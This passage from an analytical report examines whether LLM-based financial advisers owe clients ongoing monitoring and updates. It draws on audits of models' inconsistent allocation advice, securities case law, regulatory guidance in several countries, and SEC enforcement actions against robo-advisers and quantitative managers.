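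Ross and Lo argue that advice so dependent on one factor is unsuitable by legal standards. This goes too far, since FINRA accepts that the importance of each factor varies from case to case, and risk tolerance should strongly influence how much a client holds in shares. The predictive weights also depend on which clients the researchers invented. The shortest investment timeline they used was one to five years, so the audit could not show whether the models would give different advice for a deadline in 18 months than for one in five years.

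The result is still worrying for the client with the chip shares, because a model that relies mainly on stated risk tolerance would tend to recommend more in shares than the client's deadline justifies.

### The same client, asked twice

People often answer the same risk question differently at different times, which makes heavy reliance on their answers more of a problem. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence of this. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households the same risk question in 2007 and 2009. In 3,712 households the same person replied both times, and 41% of those people chose a different one of the four possible answers the second time. The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some of the change was probably real, but the average answer barely moved. In a European study with no crisis between interviews,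 36% of 171 people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale of 0 to 10 after about six months.

The researchers then took 800 of the American households and described each one to seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They asked each model what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks, once with the household's 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 answer, and kept everything else the same.

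Changing only the risk answer moved the recommended stock share by an average of 10.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3 for Mistral Large 4, with the other models in between. These averages include households that gave the same answer twice. Among those that changed their answer, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of these shifts. Instructing the models to act as fiduciaries in the client's best interest made almost no difference.

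Younger clients got the least stable advice. The average swing was 20.4 points for those under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 or over. This was partly because younger clients changed their answers more often and partly because the models allowed them a wider range of stock allocations.

The audit measured consistency and did not assess whether any recommendation was right. Human advisers who relied on the same single answer would have the same problem. The survey question is also the kind of self-assessment that ESMA tells firms to avoid, and its wording mixes preference with belief. A client might choose the highest-risk answer, "Take substantial financial risks expecting to earn substantial returns", because they are very willing to risk losing money or because they expect high returns. A question about acceptable losses might produce steadier answers, but neither audit tested one.

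### Discounting an unreliable answer

If the risk answer is noisy, a statistical remedy is to give it less weight. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula from psychological testing:

estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer and m is the answer predicted from other facts about the client, such as age and income. The reliability of the answer, ρ, is the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. The multiplier λ is the proportion of the difference between x and m that the adviser should treat as real.

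In the American data, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ was 0.26 divided by 0.79, or 0.33. If the facts about a client predict an answer of 2 on the four-level scale and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33. A one-level change in the answer should therefore move the adviser's estimate by only a third of a level.

By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. That figure depends on strong assumptions. The formula treats every difference between a person's two answers as noise, even though some people's attitudes really did change. The researchers also had to estimate how each model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer, so they told the models that answers to the question were very reliable. If the true reliability were 0.8, higher than in any retest of a single question that the researchers knew of, six of the models would still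 move their advice 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly match the benchmark.

The main objection to discounting is that it overrides the client's right to say how much risk they are willing to take, because the formula partly replaces their answer with what similar people say. A crude version of this happened when the researchers added a note telling the models that the risk answer was unreliable. The models then advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold an average of 22% in stocks, up from 4%, and advised those with the two boldest answers to hold 6 to 8 points less. This moved everyone towards a generic middle portfolio, which is not what the formula prescribes.

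The objection is strongest for cautious clients. Suitability rules treat both willingness and ability to bear losses as limits on risk, so an adviser who recommends less risk than a client would tolerate can still stay within both. But if a client refused all risk, moving them to 22% in stocks breaks the limit they set, unless their answer was a mistake. The formula cannot show whether it was, because it describes how reliable answers are across a population, not why one person gave a particular answer.

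### One clarifying question

An adviser can learn more by asking the client. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 of the households, using scripted replies and a plan fixed in advance. The model saw the client's previous risk answer and a new one. The adviser asked which statement best described the client's current willingness to take risk, and whether any difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version, the answers matched and the client confirmed that nothing had changed. In the other two, the new answer was one level away from the old one, and the client said either that it was a mistake or that the change was deliberate.

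Without the clarifying question, a mistaken answer moved the recommended stock share by an average of 33.5 points. The note about unreliable answers reduced this to 17.8 points, but it also halved the models' response to deliberate changes. The clarifying question reduced it to 1.9 points, and the models still responded fully to deliberate changes. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well (2.0 points), so the improvement came from the extra information rather than the back-and-forth of a conversation.

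This test was a best case because the researchers supplied the question and the scripted clients gave unusually clear answers. It does not show whether a model would ask the question unprompted, and no client chose "uncertainty", although the question offered it. The researchers also suggest averaging a client's answers to several risk questions, or a returning client's past answers, but they did not test either.

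The question would probably miss the client whose tolerance rose with the market. That client could sincerely call the change deliberate, and in the test a deliberate change of one level moved the recommendation by an average of 36.8 points. The adviser would also need to ask why the answer had changed. If the reason was that chip shares kept going up, the adviser would learn the client's view of the market but still not know how much of the house money the client was willing to lose.

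## The duty to monitor after advice has been given

Suitability rules judge a recommendation by the facts at the time the adviser makes it. The SEC staff apply this test in their bulletin on care obligations, which does not cover monitoring. A client can therefore receive suitable advice in September and hold an unsuitable portfolio by December without anyone having broken those rules. Three other duties might bring the adviser back to the client:

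- The duty to monitor is the duty to keep checking whether advice already given is still right for the client.
- The duty to correct is the duty to withdraw or repair a statement that was wrong when the adviser made it.
- The duty to update is the duty to revise a statement that was right at the time but that events have overtaken.

The client with the chip shares has $60,000 of a $100,000 house fund in them. Advice in September to keep them all would have been unsuitable from the start, so a firm that noticed this later would have a mistake to correct, even if chip shares had risen since.

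Now suppose the client could afford to lose $10,000, and in September the adviser recommended keeping only $30,000 in chip shares. The advice was defensible, because the shares would have to fall by a third to lose the client $10,000. By the end of November the shares have fallen by a quarter, so the holding is worth $22,500 and the client can afford to lose only another $2,500. A further fall of 11% would cause that loss, so the advice needs updating even though it was right in September.

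Monitoring is how a firm finds out when its advice needs correcting or updating. A duty to update is weak without a duty to monitor, because the firm can wait until the news happens to reach it.

### Correcting and updating in securities law

In lawsuits against companies that issue shares, American courts have mostly distinguished correcting a statement from updating it. A clear example is *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (1995), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Cummins had redesigned its diesel engines in 1988 to meet new emissions standards. Alan Stransky, a shareholder, sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud. He alleged that Cummins's warranty payments in each of the first four months of 1989 were more than 50% higher than in the same months of the two previous years, while its press releases stayed optimistic.

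The Seventh Circuit accepted that a company has a duty to correct a statement about the past within a reasonable time if it believed the statement when it made it and later discovers that it was false. Stransky could therefore pursue a claim about April press releases that described the costs of the new engines as falling.

The court refused to recognise a duty to update forecasts. Rule 10b-5 covers statements that are misleading in light of the circumstances when they are made, so later events cannot turn an honest forecast into fraud. A company is liable for a forecast only if it made the forecast in bad faith or without a reasonable basis. Several other courts accept a duty to update in limited circumstances, where investors still have reason to rely on the old statement.

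This law binds issuers of securities, not advisers. Cummins was speaking to the whole market and had not agreed to look after anyone's savings, so the case does not settle what M1 owes a client. Its distinction between correcting and updating is still useful for LLM-based advisers. If a firm finds that its model misstated a share price or invented an earnings figure in one conversation, it can search its records for every client who received the same figure and correct it without predicting the market. Updating a recommendation requires the firm to judge how much the new evidence matters, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

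### What the SEC expects of investment advisers

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the main American text on monitoring by investment advisers, and it also applies to robo-advisers. Under it, the duty of care, which is one half of an adviser's fiduciary duty, includes giving advice and monitoring over the course of the relationship. The adviser must do both as often as the client's best interest requires, given the agreed scope of the adviser's services.

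According to the SEC, an adviser who has an ongoing relationship with a client and charges a regular fee based on the client's assets has a relatively extensive duty to monitor. An adviser who sells a single financial plan for a one-time fee is unlikely to have this duty unless the adviser and client expressly agree to it. If the agreement sets no limit on the duty, the length and nature of the arrangement indicate how much monitoring the adviser owes.

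An LLM service with a flat monthly subscription does not quite fit either example. The recurring payment suggests an ongoing relationship, but it does not grow with the portfolio and may mostly pay for other things.

An adviser and client can also agree on how often the adviser reviews the portfolio, for example monthly or quarterly, with extra checks when markets move. The SEC treats the frequency of reviews, and whether the adviser will check the portfolio after relevant market events between them, as material facts. The adviser must fully disclose both and obtain the client's informed consent. So an LLM-based adviser may be able to limit itself to quarterly reviews, but only if it tells the client that it won't check the portfolio in between and the client consents.

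How often to monitor also depends on the investment. Leveraged and inverse exchange-traded products, which aim to multiply or reverse an index's movements, rarely suit retail clients and would require daily monitoring when they do. Ordinary chip shares do not need daily monitoring, but having 60% of a house deposit in one industry is a reason to check more than once a year.

The SEC cites the law professor Arthur Laby, who writes that an adviser who has agreed to supervise an account continuously must do so even if the account is non-discretionary, meaning that the client authorises every trade. M1 Advisor's inability to place trades would therefore not by itself excuse it from monitoring. The duty to monitor also generally covers all the personalised advice an adviser gives, including advice about whether a type of account still suits the client.

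In an ongoing relationship, the adviser generally also has to keep its information about the client up to date. The SEC's examples of events that might require a new inquiry are a change in tax law and news that the client has retired, married or divorced. A market fall is not among them, presumably because it doesn't change most people's goals. But it can change a client's risk capacity, as it did for the client who could afford to lose $10,000 in September but only $2,500 by December.

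The SEC set out these duties in an interpretation, not a rule. Some commenters asked it to write rule text, but it declined because it wanted a standard flexible enough for different services. It enforces the duty through the antifraud provisions of the Advisers Act, one of which can be violated through negligence alone. But the release does not give a monitoring schedule that an engineer could program.

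### Brokers who agree to monitor

The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) imposes no general duty on brokers to monitor an account after making a recommendation. According to a summary by the IRI (2022), a trade body for the retirement-income industry, a broker can agree with a customer to monitor the account at a set frequency, but must then disclose the scope and terms of the monitoring.

If a broker who has agreed to monitor a customer's account reviews it and says nothing, the SEC counts the silence as an implicit recommendation to hold, and that recommendation must be in the customer's best interest. According to a commentary on JD Supra, this will lead to more regulatory action and customer claims.

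Suppose a broker promises a client that its LLM service will review the client's investments at the end of each month. On 31 October, the review shows that chip shares have fallen 15% since the start of the month, but the service sends no message. The broker's silence would count as a recommendation to hold, and the broker would need a reasonable basis for believing that holding was in the client's best interest. If the broker had never promised a review, its silence would not count as a recommendation.

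### A broker that did not pass on a changed forecast

A lawsuit over currency trading shows how little a broker may owe a client after giving advice if it has not promised to monitor the client's investments. Henryk de Kwiatkowski, the founder of an aircraft leasing and sales company, was convinced the dollar would rise over time. By his account, his broker at Bear Stearns, Albert Sabini, told him in October 1994 that it was the time to buy dollars. Within a month, de Kwiatkowski had sold 65,000 futures contracts on the Swiss franc, the pound, the yen and the German mark, a bet that those currencies would fall against the dollar.

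The contracts covered $6.5 billion of currency. De Kwiatkowski put up only a fraction of that sum but took the gains and losses on all of it. At one point he held 30% of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's open contracts in some currencies. In November, Sabini sent him a report in which Bear's chief economist, Wayne Angell, called the dollar undervalued. De Kwiatkowski said the report influenced his decision to extend the whole position past December.

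By 21 December he was $228 million ahead. He then lost $112 million on 28 December, $98 million on 9 January and $70 million on 19 January, though he won some back in between and was still $34 million ahead overall. He consulted Bear as the dollar fell. After the 9 January loss, Angell told him that the dollar would recover, and he decided to stay in the market.

In February 1995, two salesmen in Bear's futures department downgraded their outlook for the dollar to "negative" in their monthly report. They mainly cited the economic crisis in Mexico, steps by the Federal Reserve and an expected rise in German interest rates. They thought the mark and the franc were especially likely to strengthen, and de Kwiatkowski had bet against both. He testified that he never received the report. The dollar fell sharply in early March, and by March 6 Bear had closed his last contracts, leaving him with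 a net loss of $215 million.

De Kwiatkowski sued, claiming that Bear had not properly warned him about the risks of so large a position, had not passed on its staff's more pessimistic forecasts, and had given him bad advice about when to get out. In May 2000 a jury found Bear negligent and awarded him $111.5 million, although it rejected his claim that Bear had breached a fiduciary duty. The trial judge added $53 million in interest.

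In *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co.* (2002), the Second Circuit threw out the client's whole award. The account was non-discretionary, and a broker's duties on such an account ordinarily begin and end with each transaction. Giving advice once does not oblige the broker to keep giving it. De Kwiatkowski often spoke to his broker, Sabini, sometimes several times a day, and had access to the firm's leading economists. But he had also signed agreements that made him solely responsible for his investments, and he could not reasonably have believed that Bear had taken charge of the account.

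The judges also worried that if brokers had to pass on everything relevant, a customer who lost money could look back for some fact the broker had not sent and testify that it would have changed his mind. They declined to treat Bear's internal standards as legal duties because that would penalise firms for being stricter than the law requires.

Even if Bear had owed him the February report, he would have had trouble proving that it mattered. He had already lost enormous sums in single days and carried on, so the court thought it "pure speculation" that one more forecast would have made him cautious.

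The Second Circuit left one exception, for "special circumstances" that make a client dependent on the broker. It covers clients who have impaired faculties, have an unusually close relationship with the broker, or are so inexperienced that the broker in effect controls the account. De Kwiatkowski was nothing like these clients.

The case arose under New York law, and Bear was not acting as an investment adviser, so the decision does not exempt M1 or Coinbase Advisors from the SEC's interpretation. Paul, Weiss, a law firm that had filed a brief supporting Bear for a securities industry association, argued that lawyers could cite the decision as good law in most American jurisdictions. The firm was not neutral, but the court did rely on decisions from several other states.

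In one of those decisions, from Mississippi in 1991, the court reasoned that a broker "simply could not physically perform" a duty to tell every customer every relevant fact. That was a good reason to limit the duty for human brokers using telephones, but it has weakened because a firm with LLMs could come much closer to performing it. The worries about hindsight and causation apply equally to software because they don't depend on how hard it is to send messages.

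### Pension trustees

Trustees who invest other people's pensions have a much stronger duty. In 2007, employees of the energy company Edison International sued over mutual funds that their pension plan had bought in 1999 and 2002. The plan held the retail versions, which charged higher fees than the wholesale versions. The employees had six years to sue, so their claims about the 1999 purchases seemed too late. They argued that the plan's fiduciaries had a continuing duty to monitor the investments, and had kept breaching it during the six years before the suit.

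According to SCOTUSblog's *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that there is a duty to monitor investments, and that employees can sue within six years of a breach. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider what the duty required. The duty to monitor is separate from the duty to choose investments prudently, so making a good purchase in 1999 does not excuse neglecting it for years afterwards.

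The justices did not decide what should prompt a review. Mann explains in *Opinion analysis* that Edison had conceded that it must monitor periodically, but insisted that it need re-evaluate an investment only after a significant change. The employees wanted more general supervision. The opinion refers to considering all investments "at regular intervals", which helps the employees. The designers of an LLM-based adviser face the same choice. They can have the software check every portfolio on the first of the month, when chip shares fall by a certain amount, or both.

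Much of the difference between the two cases comes from who controls the investments. Pension trustees choose the funds on offer, and an employee cannot replace them with cheaper ones. De Kwiatkowski decided on every trade himself. A client whose adviser has no authority to trade is in between, since the client makes the decisions but may be paying the adviser to monitor the investments.

### Periodic reviews and fees for no service

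In the EU, a firm that gives investment advice can choose whether to reassess suitability periodically, but it must tell the client beforehand whether it will. If it does, Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires a reassessment at least once a year, and more often where the client's risk profile or the type of investment calls for it. The firm must also disclose how often it will reassess, any conditions that would trigger a reassessment, and how it will communicate an updated recommendation. Firms that manage portfolios with discretion have further reporting duties, including notifying clients of large losses. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

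An annual review is slow for a client who plans to buy a house in 18 months. A client who took advice in September 2026 might not have a review until September 2027, long after the autumn drop in share prices and only six months before the purchase. The firm would have to argue that a client with most of a house fund in chip shares did not need an earlier review.

UK firms have faced questions about whether they carry out even annual reviews. Since the end of 2012, advisers there have generally been allowed to charge an ongoing fee only if they provide an ongoing service. In 2024 the FCA asked the largest advice firms whether clients were getting the reviews they paid for, and it published the results in February 2025. Firms had delivered about 83% of the reviews. In another 15% of cases the client declined or did not respond, and in fewer than 2% the firm had made no attempt. These figures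 do not measure whether the advice changed when it should have. St James's Place, one of the biggest firms, had by then set aside £426 million for possible refunds to clients for whom it could not show that it had provided the service.

The FCA has since moved towards more flexible reviews. The FCA's *CP26/10* (2026) opened a consultation in March on simplifying the advice rules, and the proposals included changes to the annual suitability review. Bruns (2026), in *Ongoing review flexibility and the advice gap*, thought a more flexible, client-centred approach logical. The managing director of an advice firm was warier: "We shouldn't solve one problem by creating another", wrote Wealthall (2026), in *Is there still a place for annual suitability reviews?*

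On 2 December the FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) set out final rules and guidance, which are meant to make it easier for firms to offer limited advice and tiers of ongoing service for customers with different needs. Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* that the rules on limited advice take effect on 2 June 2027. Tiers might suit LLM-based advisers well, because a firm could sell automated checks cheaply and charge more for a human review. The client's choice of tier would also be good evidence of what the firm had promised.

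In Australia, a royal commission heard in 2018 that large financial groups had charged customers for ongoing advice they never received, and had kept charging some customers after they died. By the end of 2022, six of the largest institutions had paid or offered A$4.7 billion in compensation for these "fees for no service" and for advice that broke the rules, according to ASIC. In 2020 the Federal Court ordered two pension trustees owned by National Australia Bank to pay A$57.5 million over such fees. Australian advisers now need a client's consent every year to keep charging an ongoing fee. A reform that took effect in January 2025 cut the paperwork but kept this requirement.

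Regulators had to show only that the client had paid for a service and not received it, not that the adviser should have foreseen a market fall. An LLM-based adviser that advertises monitoring would be open to the same claim if its monitoring program stopped running and nobody noticed, and regulators could establish the failure from its own logs.

### Does a service that remembers the client owe updates?

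Most services with an LLM say little about what they will do between conversations. The best argument that they owe the client something anyway runs as follows:

1. An adviser's duty to monitor follows the scope of its relationship with the client.
2. That scope depends on what the client reasonably expects.
3. A service that remembers the client and is always available leads the client to expect news when its advice changes.
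4. The firm behind the service therefore owes the client continuing updates.

The opening premise is close to the SEC's view that an investment adviser's specific obligations depend on what the adviser has agreed to do for the client. European rules and Regulation Best Interest also start from the service the firm has offered or agreed to provide. But the premise assumes an advisory relationship, which a chatbot company would deny having.

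Premise 2 is too strong. The SEC refers to the agreed scope, and de Kwiatkowski's expectations did not override the documents he had signed. Still, courts usually infer what people agreed from what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, so expectations matter when the firm has caused them. British law goes further, since the Consumer Duty requires firms to act in line with the reasonable expectations of retail customers. A safer premise is that the scope depends on what the firm's words and conduct lead a reasonable client to expect.

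Premise 3 is an empirical claim with little evidence behind it. The FCA's survey of young investors does not show whether they expect a chatbot to contact them. A chatbot's constant availability is weak evidence that they do. An all-night pharmacy does not phone its customers, and de Kwiatkowski could reach his broker whenever he liked.

A service's memory of earlier conversations is better evidence that the client has reason to expect monitoring. Suppose the client returns in November to ask about mortgages, and the service remembers the house purchase but does not mention the chip shares. The client could easily conclude that the September advice still stands. Unprompted messages would be better evidence still. A client who has received warnings about a low bank balance and a rising bill has some reason to think that silence about the chip shares means nothing is wrong with them. Origin's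 service, which runs checks and suggests actions, is more likely to create this expectation than a chatbot that only answers questions.

An inexperienced client might also rely on the exception for special circumstances. Someone who follows a chatbot's every recommendation has arguably given it control of the account. But the exception protects people whom a broker could exploit, and it is hard to predict whether a court would extend it to a program that cannot trade. The exception would not obviously help the client with the chip shares, who has a firm view of the market and may well ignore advice to sell.

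Even if all three premises hold, they support only a duty to check the advice at some reasonable frequency and to tell the client if it has changed. That is weaker than a duty to provide "continuing updates", such as a message every time chip shares fall.

A firm might reply that it disclaimed the duty. For a registered investment adviser, this defense is limited because clients, however sophisticated, cannot waive the federal fiduciary duty. A contract term denying that the adviser is a fiduciary conflicts with the Investment Advisers Act, but the SEC allows a firm to limit its service, for example by not checking investments between conversations, if it fully discloses the limit and the client gives informed consent.

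The SEC is also critical of hedge clauses, which are meant to protect an adviser from liability. It sees few circumstances, if any, in which an adviser could properly use one to avoid liability to a retail client for claims that the client cannot waive. Such a clause would probably mislead clients into not exercising their rights.

The SEC requires advisers to monitor at a frequency that serves the client's best interest, but it also lets the adviser and client narrow this duty by agreement. It does not say what happens if a client agrees to no monitoring when their position plainly needs it. The SEC does say that disclosure and consent do not by themselves satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest, so an adviser who relied on such an agreement would be taking a risk. A disclaimer is also less convincing if the product contradicts it, as when a firm tells clients at sign-up that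 it does not watch their investments but then sends them a portfolio commentary every Friday.

Firms may also argue that a low subscription fee does not cover constant monitoring. This might justify having no human review, and the SEC treats the fee as evidence of how much monitoring the client can expect. The lack of automatic checks is harder to justify, because having software compare each client's old recommendations with new prices costs much less than having an adviser do it.

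The reply I would expect to succeed most often in court is that the client starts every conversation.

A firm can argue that each question is a separate piece of one-off advice, which carries no duty to monitor. This defence is good for a chatbot with no memory, but weaker for a service that uses a client's September conversation to answer a question in November, because the firm is then treating the two as parts of one relationship.

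None of the three replies would defeat a narrower duty. When a client comes back, a service that remembers its earlier recommendation should check it against current evidence before answering, even if the new question is about something else. The service would not have to monitor evidence between conversations or contact clients first, so a client who never came back would not be told of any change. For a regulated adviser, this would be a small extension of existing duties, since SEC staff already expect advice not to be based on outdated information about the client. In the example, the client who asked about mortgages in November would also learn that the advice on chip shares needed to be reviewed.

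### The client with the chip shares under each arrangement

If a client got advice from a general-purpose chatbot, the company behind it would say that it gave no regulated advice and has no duty to monitor. Even if an American court decided that the company was an investment adviser, a single answer would resemble a one-time financial plan, and the client would probably have no right to later warnings. Linked accounts, saved memories and a paid subscription would each strengthen the client's case, but none would be decisive. Consumer-protection or contract law might still require the company to correct a false statement about a share price, depending on the company's terms and what it knew.

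A client of a registered service such as M1 Advisor is in a much better position. M1 accepts a fiduciary duty, and an ongoing relationship implies monitoring unless the client has knowingly agreed to less. The timing of the checks matters a great deal. A check on 31 October would have found the $60,000 holding down to about $50,800, before it lost another $5,900 in November. Quarterly checks at the end of September and December would have missed the whole fall. Barnes's distinction between failed advice and a falling investment is a fair answer to a client who complains about the fall itself, but not to one who complains that M1 skipped a check it had agreed to make.

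A firm whose robo-adviser uses an LLM for conversation must monitor the portfolio it manages, and it can usually trade without waiting for the client. But a rules-based portfolio for a house purchase in 18 months is very unlikely to hold 60% in chip shares, so the shares are more likely to be in an outside account that the client mentioned in the chat. If the LLM gave personal advice about them, the SEC's interpretation generally extends the duty to monitor to that advice. A firm that wants to monitor only the managed portfolio needs to make this clear and get the client's consent.

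When a human adviser uses an LLM behind the scenes, the adviser and the firm owe the duty to monitor, and that duty is extensive if the client pays an ongoing fee. After a bad month for chip shares, the software makes it easier to find every client who has too much invested in them, which may in time raise the standard of care that clients can expect. The software also leaves a record, and if it flagged this client on 31 October and the adviser ignored the flag, the client's lawyer would certainly want to see that record. The Second Circuit accepted that a firm's failure to follow its own procedures might be evidence of carelessness, provided that the firm already owed a duty. A broker who sold the client the shares and never agreed to monitor them would probably have no duty to do so, even if the broker used the software.

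## What robo-adviser guidance and enforcement cases established

A firm that leaves its monitoring to software is still responsible for making sure it happens. The SEC has applied this principle to robo-advisers, and to fund managers that use computer models to invest, since at least 2011. Most of the cases concern software that did less than the firm had told clients it would, and they are the closest thing to precedent for LLM-based advisers.

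### The SEC staff's guidance and examinations

In February 2017 the SEC's staff issued guidance for robo-advisers, which appears in full in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The guidance covers the firm's disclosures, how its questionnaire gathers information, and its compliance programme, meaning the written policies and checks that keep a registered adviser within the law. It has no legal force and mostly lists things a firm "should consider".

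Several of the suggested disclosures concern changing markets. A firm should consider telling clients that its algorithm might rebalance their accounts without regard to market conditions, that it may not address prolonged market changes, and that staff may not monitor each account. The firm should also describe when it would override the algorithm, for example by halting trading. A firm could give all these warnings and still run software that never responded to a crash. The SEC's 2019 interpretation ties monitoring to the client's best interest, which makes that practice harder to defend.

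The staff asked whether clients' questionnaire answers were enough to support ongoing advice as well as the initial recommendation. They also suggested compliance measures: firms should test their code before it goes live and periodically afterwards, oversee outside suppliers, and tell clients about code changes that may materially affect their portfolios. Telling clients about such changes would be demanding for an LLM service that replaces its model several times a year.

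The SEC's examiners later checked how such firms operated. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) summarises their findings, published that November. Nearly every firm examined received a deficiency letter listing problems to fix. Many did not test whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some had no adequate procedure for asking whether a client's circumstances had changed, so their advice could rest on an old questionnaire. The examiners also warned that weak oversight made errors more likely, including "coding insufficient to address unforeseen or unusual market conditions". They mostly wrote "many" or "most" instead of giving failure rates.

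The examiners recognised firms that tested their algorithms at least quarterly. Dechert, a law firm with clients in the industry, objected that some of the staff's expectations assumed a degree of coordination between compliance staff, investment managers and programmers that was "not yet practicable".

### Guidance from Australia and Europe, and on generative AI

Under ASIC's Regulatory Guide 255, issued in August 2016, a licensed firm that gives digital advice should review and update its algorithms whenever a market change, new law or other factor may make them out of date. The firm should also be able to suspend the advice if it finds an error likely to cause losses, and to reconstruct changes to its algorithms over seven years. ESMA's suitability guidelines similarly tell firms to review their algorithms when market changes may affect how well the algorithms work.

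This is close to a duty to update, but it applies to the algorithm, not to advice a client has already received. After the October fall in chip shares, a firm could improve its system so that new clients got better advice in November, yet never contact the client who had asked in September. Neither regulator defines how large a market change must be before this applies.

Newer guidance covers generative AI. In May 2024, ESMA stated that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers employees' use of tools such as ChatGPT without the firm's approval. In March 2025, ESMA warned investors that publicly available AI tools may rely on outdated information. In October 2024, ASIC reported that nearly half of the 23 licensed firms it reviewed had no policy on consumer fairness or bias in their use of AI.

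FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 makes the most practical suggestion for updating advice, which is that firms store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. Without these records, a firm that discovered a fault in one version could not find the clients who had received hold recommendations from that version.

Chris Stanley, a lawyer who works with investment advisers, wrote in 2025 that the SEC had no rules specific to AI, so advisers had to apply their existing duties. SEC examiners had announced that they might look in depth at the policies and disclosures of advisers that use AI in portfolio management.

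### Monitoring that fell short of the promise

The SEC brought its first two enforcement actions against robo-advisers on the same day in December 2018 (SEC, 2018). Hedgeable, the smaller firm, paid $80,000 for misleading performance comparisons based on less than 4% of its client accounts. The other case, against Wealthfront, concerned monitoring.

Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting. Its software sold investments that had fallen in value, so that clients could set the losses against taxable gains, and bought similar ones to keep the portfolio balanced. American tax law disallows the loss in a wash sale, where the investor buys the same or a substantially identical security within 30 days of the sale. From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid any transaction that might trigger a wash sale.

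Wealthfront told clients in its tax-loss harvesting program that it monitored their accounts for wash sales, but according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), it had not programmed its software to do so. Rebalancing or a trade ordered by the client could cause a wash sale, and at least 31% of the enrolled accounts had at least one. The harm was small, since wash sales came to about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested between 2014 and 2016. Wealthfront had to pay a $250,000 penalty and send every client a copy of the order.

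Betterment's software monitored accounts less often than the firm claimed. Its tax-loss harvesting scanned each account every trading day until January 2016, when limits on trading volume led the firm to split clients into two groups and scan them on alternate days. The software could then miss a one-day price dip for half the clients. Betterment did not analyse how the change affected clients or tell them about it, and some of its marketing continued to refer to daily scans until 2019.

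The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) also describes two coding errors that switched off tax-loss harvesting for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. Each error lasted more than two years. Betterment's own checks caught neither, and it learned of one from a client and the other from an outside adviser. It had also failed to tell clients that combining its portfolios with another manager's could limit harvesting. Altogether, clients lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The change in frequency accounted for $1.9 million of that, or about $76 for each of the roughly 25,000 clients it affected. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went into a fund for affected clients. The median payment was expected to be less than $100, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023).

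Two further findings bear directly on LLM services. In July 2018 Betterment added a term to its client contract disclaiming any guarantee about how often it would harvest losses. It did not notify existing clients, because under the contract they were expected to check the website for changes. The SEC treated this as a breach of fiduciary duty. Betterment also could not produce accurate records of which clients had enabled the service before October 2017. An LLM-based adviser that lets clients turn market alerts on and off would need the same kind of records.

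The order also weakens Dechert's objection about coordination. In April 2021, months before the law firm raised it, Betterment began requiring compliance staff and engineers to review its disclosures together every year and gave engineers more detailed guidance on when to consult lawyers.

### Faults the firm knew about

AXA Rosenberg, which managed money for institutions, had a much more expensive failure. One part of its model estimated risks, such as having too much invested in one industry. Another part, the optimizer, balanced those risks against expected returns and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers made an error connecting it to the optimizer.

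Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert them to a common scale. A 5% risk sent as 0.05, for example, would be read as 0.05%. The optimizer therefore gave far too little weight to risks that many companies share, such as those affecting a whole industry.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), an employee found a coding error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately, but a senior official told staff to keep quiet about it and leave it in place until the next version. Clients were already complaining that they had too much invested in certain industries. The firm blamed market volatility for poor results that the error had partly caused. It corrected the code for American portfolios in September and for the others by early November, but did not tell clients until 15 April 2010, almost ten months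 after the discovery.

The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and caused losses of $216.8 million. The firm repaid the full amount and paid a $25 million penalty. The model's creator, Barr Rosenberg, separately paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to the SEC.

Barnes's distinction between failed advice and an investment that merely went down depends on the firm knowing and admitting which occurred. AXA Rosenberg's clients could not tell, because they saw only that their portfolios had done badly in a bad market. The client with the chip shares would be in the same position if a broken news search had caused an LLM service to miss the October fall.

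The Aegon case shows that withdrawing a faulty model without telling investors is not enough. Aegon USA Investment Management and its Transamerica affiliates sold funds and strategies that they said would follow quantitative models. According to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018), one inexperienced junior analyst had built the models, which contained many errors and did not work as promised. When two of the firms learned of the errors, they stopped using the models but did not tell investors why or disclose the errors. The four companies paid $97.6 million, including a $36.3 million penalty, and all of it went to investors. Two executives also paid penalties of $65,000 and $25,000.

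In January 2025 the SEC settled with the hedge fund manager Two Sigma over weaknesses in its controls. By March 2019, its employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of its investment models that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not properly address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led to trades that the firm would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost out, and paid $90 million in penalties. The case extends the principle from errors that have already distorted a calculation to known weaknesses that could cause such errors.

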